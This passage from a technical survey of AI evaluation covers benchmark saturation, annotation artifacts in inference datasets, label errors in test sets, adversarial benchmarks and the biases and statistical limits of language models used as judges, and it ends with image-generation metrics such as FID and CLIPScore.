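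GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and by mid-2024 models from several companies scored about 88%. Vendrow and colleagues note that the best scores had passed 90% by January 2025. Developers have since largely moved on to harder exams. As of December 2026, MMLU can still show that a small model is weak, but it can't rank the leading models. Its replacements have not lasted either. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote that people create and solve new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity".

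### Guessing the label from half the item

A model can also score well without doing the task. The clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

For SNLI, a large inference dataset from 2015, crowdworkers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis alone should not reveal whether it follows from the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label.

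| Test set | Most common label | Classifier that saw only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits, which researchers call annotation artifacts. To write a false sentence quickly, a worker could add "nobody" or "no", or say that someone was sleeping. For a true one, the worker could replace "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer and often added a purpose for the action. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which paired the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

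Models that read both the premise and the hypothesis also relied partly on clues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. It must have used the premise too to do so well on the second group. Those items may also be harder for unrelated reasons, so the gap may overstate the effect of the clues.

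Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem, because if researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes evidence for the other two labels. The problem is also widespread. Poliak and colleagues (2018), as cited in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

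MultiNLI is one of GLUE's nine tasks, so GLUE inherited its artifacts. GLUE also came with a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 inference items, on which hypothesis-only classifiers did no better than chance. In 2019, when models passed the human average on the main benchmark, they scored 0.42 on this set against 0.80 for human experts, on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect. The set concentrates on difficult constructions such as double negation, so it doesn't measure everyday performance, but the gap suggests that the main score overstated the models' language understanding.

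Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data that language models wrote. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models seem to produce similar artifacts.

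### Audits of the answer key

Checking every label in a large test set takes a lot of work, so auditors usually use a program to find the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. For each dataset, they compared the labels with a model's predictions on items it had not trained on. From this they estimated how often each class was mislabeled as each other class, such as tigers labeled "cheetah". This gave an expected number of errors, and they flagged that many items, starting with those where the model most strongly predicted another label.

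Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of them in the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged items were errors. The overall error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick sketches. It was nearly 6% in ImageNet.

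Label errors made scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, inaccurate, but correcting them did not change the ranking of models. On the mislabelled items, however, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse against the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled items in ImageNet rose by 6 percentage points, a small network would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels.

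Checking MMLU's questions required subject knowledge, so for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether it was the labelled one. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. More than 9% of the sample was faulty. Because the subjects differ in size, the researchers weighted the results by subject size and estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole test.

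The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had a fault, and 33% had the wrong label, probably because a program had misread the textbook the questions came from. In college chemistry, the endings of questions that ran over several lines had become option A. By contrast, Vendrow and colleagues found only 2 bad questions out of 270 in high-school mathematics.

Gema and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they scored models only on the sound questions. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. The change in rank is limited evidence because only 43 sound virology questions remained, and Llama, with 40 correct answers (93%), was just one answer ahead of the models in fifth place, with 39 (91%).

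Vendrow and colleagues also tried to make test sets on which a model could score 100%, which they call platinum benchmarks. They took samples from 15 older benchmarks and checked them all as they had checked GSM8K. In three reading tests, including SQuAD 2.0, up to 30% of the questions had problems. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that can't be answered from the paragraph, and workers sometimes made these by changing a word in an ordinary question, which produced questions such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

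On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty items. Yet on most of the cleaned versions, no model answered every item correctly. For example, when asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time.

### What a 6% error rate does to scores above 90%

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 60 of them are labeled with the wrong answer. A system that always answers correctly scores 94%. The table adds three imperfect models, A, B and C. A and B match none of the wrong labels, while C matches half of them, perhaps because its training data included the answer key.

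| Model | Correct on the 940 sound questions | Matches on the 60 wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 940 (100%) | 0 | 94.0% |
| A | 902 (96%) | 0 | 90.2% |
| B | 921 (98%) | 0 | 92.1% |
| C | 893 (95%) | 30 | 92.3% |

B makes half as many real mistakes as A, but judged by score alone, it appears to make only about a fifth fewer (7.9% versus 9.8%). C is the worst of the three but has the highest score.

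A larger test reduces sampling error but not the share of faulty questions. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is only 0.25 points and a gap of 0.7 points is statistically significant. But at an error rate of 6.49%, about 900 of its questions are faulty, and a model could gain 0.7 points by matching the labels on 100 of them. The ceiling for a model that answers correctly is probably somewhat above 93.5%, because some of the faulty questions are only unclear or have two right answers, and a good model will sometimes choose the labelled one. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests that the models had memorised some labels.

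### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, wanted to keep fixed test sets but build them better, and they set out four criteria for doing so. Items should be varied and free of artifacts, so that a high score means a model can do the task across the full range of language involved. Labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters, and it should not reward models for harmful social bias. Bowman and Dahl thought that no existing benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four criteria.

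The requirement for unambiguous labels is hard to meet because careful people can disagree. Most Americans would say that someone who ate a burrito did not eat a sandwich, for example, but some regulators have said the opposite. People answer such questions with their own opinions, but a trained model predicts the label most workers chose, so it can outscore every individual on ambiguous items without understanding them any better. This is another reason to distrust the early "superhuman" scores.

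As models improve, a test set needs more questions to detect the same proportional drop in errors. Going from 80 to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does going from 98 to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimated that detecting the second improvement takes about 100 times as many questions. The formula for two independent scores gives a smaller factor of about 12, from roughly 12,000 questions to 147,000, because scores near 100% vary less. Bowman and Dahl recommended harder items where possible and much more checking of labels. They also suggested combining crowdworkers with experts to write the items, since experts on their own tend to test the phenomena they already study.

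### Dynabench and items written to fool a model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing fixed tests with tests that are updated in rounds. On its website, a person writes an item intended to make a current model fail and immediately sees the model's answer. Other people check the successful items, because a mislabelled item also looks like a success. The items become test and training data, a stronger model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

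The method had already produced hard tests such as Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset built over three such rounds. Models that scored over 90% on SNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds. But the work slowed as the models improved, and in the later rounds crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. In a similar project on reading comprehension, stronger models also led workers to write questions that other people found harder.

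Bowman and Dahl objected that items chosen because one model fails on them are not a fair sample of the task. A test built this way leaves out whatever that model already does well and favours any model that makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each fail independently on 10% of all items. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. A developer could therefore top the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes but is no better overall. Tedeschi and colleagues add that such tests can give too much weight to rare cases.

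Kiela and colleagues argued that when people rely on a system for something critical, its worst case matters more than its average case. This is a reason to use items written to fool models when looking for faults, but not when ranking models by general ability. For the fourth round of the inference task, they also planned to have writers face two models of different designs, so that the items would depend less on one model's weaknesses. A second model reduces this bias but does not remove it, because a third model that makes unusual mistakes would still have an advantage.

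Bowman and Dahl suggested a fairer way to use adversarial writers. People would try to fool every competing model, and the model hardest to fool would win. Developers would hold these contests occasionally and use an ordinary test set for routine measurement.

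## Language models as judges, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, closed-ended benchmarks measured little of what people liked in the new chat assistants. Meta's LLaMA-13B language model scored 47.0% on MMLU, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after extra training on conversations, scored 52.1%. But when GPT-4 graded their replies to open-ended questions out of 10, LLaMA averaged 2.6 and Vicuna 6.4.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for human raters. BLEU penalises a good answer if its wording differs from the reference answer. A judge model avoids this problem because it needs no reference, but its verdicts depend on the model's knowledge and biases.

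### How MT-Bench works

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one writing question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer or answers, and instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Prompts for comparisons also include an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

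In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but covering every pair among 50 models takes 1,225 comparisons. Single-answer grading needs only one score per answer, though the scores may shift if the evaluator switches judges.

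To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on replies to the first question, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

These averages depend on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of votes when one model was much better than the other, but on only about 70% when the two were close. Developers of leading models usually need to compare models of similar quality.

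When a human voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick the answer in a particular place, usually the first. Researchers measure it by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, so they were similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 24%. Researchers usually correct for the bias by running both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice, which doubles the number of calls to the judge and produces more ties.

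One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the reworded copy was inserted before the original list, making the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated 21 of the 23 padded answers above the original answers, while GPT-4 did so for only two.

Self-preference is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with human verdicts on the same answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered this inconclusive because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner,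 Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites later studies in which models rated their own outputs above those of other models.

### Bias rates for newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges for 12 kinds of bias using the same method. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and made an irrelevant change that favoured the other, such as making it longer or telling the judge that most people preferred it. They counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

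| Judge | Correct verdicts lost, all biases | Length | Position | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 21.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 2.2 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 22.5% | 7.9% | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 2.1 points |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, is smaller because some wrong verdicts also became right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291. Some of those gains may come from random variation or a bias in the opposite direction, so the first column overstates how far the changes pushed the stronger judges towards worse answers.

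All five of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 judges, including newer models. The researchers built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to about half of them. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted wins to look for the five answers with no false statements. They found half of the five on average with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and all five with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8.

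Both of the newer judges still tended to pick the first answer. The fitted position effects imply that, given two equally good answers, GPT-5.1 would pick the first 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 80% of the time. This didn't harm the ranking because each pair appeared in both orders. The estimates are rough, since GPT-5.1 judged three sets of answers and Opus only one.

A judge that resists padding can still be swayed by other superficial features. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and similar signs of evidence, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the version with these additions 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the effect, and the source labels seemed to matter most.

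Telling the judges to ignore citations reduced this bias, but strict instructions also made them miss real differences between answers. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one without citations had more complete reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the fuller answer in 91 of the pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges began to call some of these pairs ties, although they still chose the right answer over the wrong one in at least 93% of clear conflicts. Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate calls, one to remove the citation formatting and one to compare what was left. This way, the judges picked the fuller answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

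### When correcting for length makes a ranking worse

Evaluators often try to remove length bias statistically. They assume that an answer's apparent quality in a judge's verdicts has two parts:

apparent quality = true quality + c × length

Corrections for length bias estimate c, the judge's preference for length, and subtract its effect from each answer's apparent quality. Xu and colleagues showed that comparisons between answers can't determine c on their own. Suppose a long answer has an apparent quality of 3 and a short one 2, with lengths coded as 1 and 0. If c is 0, the long answer is better. If c is 1, they are equally good, and if c is 2, the short one is better. All three values fit the verdicts equally well. In the paper's tests, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about c.

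The software still produces an estimate, because it assumes that true quality and length are unrelated. When longer answers really are better, the correction underestimates their quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. With the correction, the ranking found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%, averaged over 20 articles. On Nectar, a set of chatbot replies that GPT-4 had ranked, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

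The correction helped on LLMBar, which includes pairs designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, it raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. But here the researchers had used the human labels to fit the correction, so it relied on information that comparisons alone don't provide.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to check whether a judge's preference for length needs correcting. An evaluator can show the judge short and long versions of the same content, so any systematic preference must be about length. Or the evaluator can collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it improves the judge's agreement with them. In their tests, this second check never accepted a harmful correction when it used ten or more trusted comparisons, but even with 40 it accepted a helpful one only 59% of the time.

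### What 85% agreement guarantees

Removing known biases one at a time leaves the unknown ones. Dorner and colleagues instead asked what an evaluator can conclude from a judge's overall agreement with the truth. They considered tasks on which each answer is either good or bad, and defined judge bias as the model's average score from the judge minus its true score:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

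Here b is the share of the model's answers that are good, p is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The first term counts bad answers that pass, and the second counts good answers that fail. These mistakes cancel out if they are equally common, but if the judge makes only one kind, its estimate of the model's score can be off by 1 − r, where r is the share of answers it judges correctly.

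The bias can also differ between models. In this example, the judge agrees with the truth on 85 of 100 answers from each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80 | 55 |
| Good answers that the judge rejects | 15 | 0 |
| Bad answers that the judge accepts | 0 | 15 |
| Judge's score | 65 | 70 |

A judge that agrees with the correct grades on a fraction r of each model's answers can underrate one model by up to 1 − r and overrate another by the same amount. It is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 points, so the judge could rank a model below one that is 25 points worse. To guarantee the order of models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each of them.

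This is a worst case, and a judge with much lower agreement can still rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. It reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly, because its mistakes affected every model in much the same way. Biases about length, style and self-preference are more harmful because they favour particular models.

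### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

When a judge is worse than the models it judges, its mistakes depend on how good each model is. Suppose a judge supplies the answer key for a test of 100 yes/no questions and gets 20 answers wrong. Each model tested is right wherever the judge is right and may also be right on some of those 20.

| Model's true score | Of the judge's 20 wrong answers, how many the model shares | Score against the judge's key |
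|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 95 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 95 | 5 | 85 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 |

A model loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the ranking on those questions is reversed. A poor human reference has a similar effect on BLEU scores when a translation system is better than the translator.

A complete reversal of the ranking is unlikely because real models also make mistakes that the judge does not, and questions with more than two options give them more ways to be wrong. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to score the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The order changed a great deal but did not reverse.

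### Combining judge scores with human labels

If people grade some of the same answers as the judge, an evaluator can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023. Suppose a judge scores N answers, and both the judge and a person score another n:

estimate = average judge score on the N answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the n answers

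Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. On another 500, it accepts 77% and people accept 71%. The judge's rate is 6 points too high, so we subtract 6 from 78 and estimate the score at 72%. On average, this correction gives the right score however biased the judge is, as long as both sets are random samples of the same model's answers.

The basic version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A refined version mixes the two estimates and gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. With the best weight, it is never less precise than human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better with the same kind of data. The gain in effective sample size has a limit:

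gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true score across the model's answers. With ρ = 0.6, ρ² is 0.36 and the gain is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. With unlimited judge scores, 1,000 human labels do the work of about 1,560, which makes the standard error 20% smaller. With 9,000 extra judge scores, they do the work of about 1,480, so most of the benefit comes early.

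| Correlation ρ | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 | 1,560 |
| 0.71 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 5,260 |

An evaluator can estimate a judge's average score more precisely by collecting more scores, but needs human labels to measure how far that average is from the truth. The size of this bias varies between models, so the evaluator has to estimate it again for each new one.

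Before judge models existed, Chaganty and colleagues (2018), as cited by Dorner and colleagues, applied an essentially equivalent method to the automatic metrics of the time and saved only about 10% of the labels.

### Why the gain stops at two

A judge's verdicts cannot correlate highly with the truth if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. This happens, for example, when the model gives 90 good answers out of 100 and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100.

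| The judge's 10 mistakes | Gain |
|---|---|
| It rejects 10 good answers | 1.80 |
| It rejects 5 good answers and accepts 5 bad ones | 1.25 |
| It accepts all 10 bad answers | 1.00 |

In the first case, the judge rejects every bad answer, but half of the answers it rejects are good. In the last case, it accepts every answer. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

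Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. The gain then can't exceed two, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human labels alone. The gain can approach two when bad answers are rare and the judge's mistakes are nearly all false alarms. If the questions have two options and the model is right wherever the judge is right, as in the reversed ranking above, the gain can't exceed 1.125.

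The proof assumes that people label a random sample of answers, that each answer is scored as either right or wrong, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the answers as interchangeable, without using their content to predict where the judge will fail. The researchers extended the result to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for prediction-powered inference.

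Swapping "right" and "wrong" shows that the cap also applies to some very hard exams. If a model solves only 30% of the questions, a judge that is wrong about at least 30% of its answers can at most double the value of the human labels.

Measured correlations on real benchmarks imply even smaller gains. On MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below two for nearly every combination of judge and model, often by a wide margin. The exception was when flagship models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the ground truth, the gain came close to two for some models but stayed below it for all of them.

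When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave probabilities instead of a single answer on MMLU, the gain rose a little for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

The researchers also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. With GPT-4 as the judge of two stronger models, the gain did not exceed two in any subject. These models are from 2024, but the cap depends only on how often the judge and the model are wrong, so it applies equally to newer models.

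This limit also applies to human judges. If a model is more accurate than the crowdworkers who grade it, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to evaluate the model.

### When checking is easier than answering

Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking a proposed answer takes only multiplication. On such tasks a judge can be more reliable than the model it judges, which raises the cap on the gain from using it. Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the gain is at most 2/ε. If the model gets 20% of answers wrong and the judge misjudges 5%, ε is 0.25 and the cap is eight. The actual gain may be much lower. It is about 3.5 if half the judge's mistakes are on correct answers and half are on wrong ones.

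Checking an answer isn't always easier for a language model than solving the problem. In one MT-Bench problem, the correct total for a purchase of books was 280 dollars, and two models answered 115 and 295. GPT-4 judged 295 correct and, in its explanation, wrongly added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When given the problem without the other answers, it correctly answered 280.

GPT-4 judged answers to mathematics questions more accurately when it was given a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues had it compare pairs of answers to ten questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That number fell to six when the prompt instructed it to solve the problem first, and to three when the prompt included a solution it had written separately beforehand. The improvement is large, though 20 trials are too few for a precise error rate.

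A judge's own solution helps it grade only the problems it can solve. For harder problems, a person still has to write the reference solution, but only once per question. Evaluators can reuse that reference for every later model, whereas human grades apply only to the answers that people graded. References work well for questions with a definite answer but less well for essays.

Tools can help for a similar reason, since a judge that runs a program on test inputs doesn't have to predict from the code whether it works. The theorem doesn't depend on how a judge reaches its verdict, so tools, references and rubrics (lists of separately scored criteria) can raise the cap only by reducing the judge's mistakes.

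Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can grade a few hundred answers by hand to measure how often the model fails and how often the judge grades its answers incorrectly. If the judge's error rate is not well below the model's failure rate, the judge can't replace most of the human labels.

### Estimators that model the judge's errors

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average score without examining what kinds of mistakes it makes. Several methods from 2026 estimate two error rates separately: how often the judge flags bad answers, and how often it wrongly flags good ones. The simplest correction then is

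failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge flags 17% of a model's answers, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the estimated failure rate is (0.17 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 16%. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly flags 7% of the good answers instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 13.7%.

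*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge has the same error rates as before. The judge would flag 23.75% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. But if people have labelled only 100 answers, 25 of them bad, the error rates are uncertain. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit to 5%, the paper's formula passes a model only if the judge flags fewer than about 19.2% of 10,000 answers.

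Almost all of that safety margin comes from having only 100 human labels. A model with a true failure rate of 19% would therefore pass only about half the time, despite the 10,000 judge scores. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects good models less often than methods based on prediction-powered inference. But evaluators can use it to see which kind of mistake the judge makes and whether a different judge would be better.

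Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the three values that best explain all the human labels and judge scores, but restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This restriction makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased, so the theorem's cap on unbiased methods does not apply.

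The gains were modest. The method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. Collecting about 10% more human labels would have the same effect. A second version, which groups answers by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to collecting about 43% more labels. The improvements were largest when there were few human labels.

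These tests were also easier than evaluating a leading model. In one, Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and in another, Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023. The researchers based the limits on the same human labels they used for the estimate, a case their mathematical analysis doesn't cover.

Their analysis also shows how much precision an evaluator loses by not knowing the judge's error rates. If the evaluator has to estimate those rates and the correlation is 0.6, 1,000 human labels and 9,000 judge scores give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,480 human labels. If the rates were known exactly, the equivalent would be about 4,240 labels, and this number would keep growing with more judge scores. An evaluator could get closer to the higher figure if error rates measured on one model also held for the next.

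### How fine-tuned judges age

Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge, which can be cheaper to run than a leading general model. These judges may become outdated as the answers they assess change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this using difficult mathematics problems with known answers. They divided models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17 to 26% of the problems and a stronger, mostly newer group that solved 42 to 50%.

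Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The researchers trained nine judges on the weaker group's answers, applying three methods to each of three base models. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's answers.

Some of that fall could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. To separate this from ageing, the researchers trained another nine judges on the stronger group's answers and tested both sets of judges on the same pairs. The newly trained judges always did better, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of these nine were also less accurate on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's, which would be surprising if the stronger group's answers were simply harder to judge. A mismatch between training and test answers explains both results better.

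On older answers, the newly trained judges did about as well as the original ones, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better, so a developer can usually replace an old judge with a new one without losing much accuracy on earlier models. In a smaller test, continuing to train an old judge on newer answers also recovered much of the lost accuracy. For two of the three base models, this worked about as well on newer answers as training a new judge from scratch.

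New questions were a bigger problem for the judges than new models. The judges were usually less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, even when the answers came from the same group of models. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for a judge built on the biggest of the three base models. Accuracy measured on familiar questions may therefore overstate how well a judge will do on a new benchmark.

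## Metrics for images, video and sound, 2016 to 2026

Thousands of different pictures would satisfy the request "a dog on a beach", so no single picture can serve as a good reference in the way that a translator's version of a sentence usually can. Metrics for generated images therefore compare whole collections of pictures, compare a picture with the request, or use another model to answer questions about the picture. All of them rely on a trained network to interpret images, so they can fail when generators start producing pictures unlike the ones that network learned from.

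### Inception Score and FID

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs (2016)* introduced the Inception Score when researchers had no good metric for comparing generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading type of image generator. The score uses Inception V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each generated image x, the network gives a probability p(y|x) for every category y. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives p(y), which shows how often the generator produces each category.

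IS = exp( average over images of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image's category and the images cover many categories. It is 10 if the network is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly over ten categories, and 1 if every image falls into the same category.

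A generator that had memorised one photograph for each of the 1,000 categories would get the maximum Inception Score of 1,000, although it could make only 1,000 pictures. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks (2020)* warns that the score may stay high when a generator produces too little variety. *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks (2021)* adds that the score is sensitive to the network's weights and has known problems on images outside ImageNet, which Inception V3 was trained on. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, concluded that the score gives no useful guidance for comparing models.

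The Inception Score never uses a real image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017, compares generated images with real ones. The same network turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2) )

μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, FID is 0 + 1 = 1, because the generated images have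 the right average but vary too little.

FID scores a set of images as a whole, so it can't identify a bad picture. It also ignores the prompts, so a generator that drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt could have a perfect FID. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumption that features learned for classifying objects can represent realism. Like BLEU, FID can penalise outputs for being better than the references, for example because they are better lit.

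### CLIPScore, TIFA and VQAScore

CLIPScore, from 2021, measures how well a picture matches its prompt without needing a reference image. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into one vector each, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them.

A single CLIP similarity score between an image and a whole sentence reflects little of how the sentence's parts fit together. "A brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same words, so a picture of either may score about the same on both. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long prompt can't affect the score.

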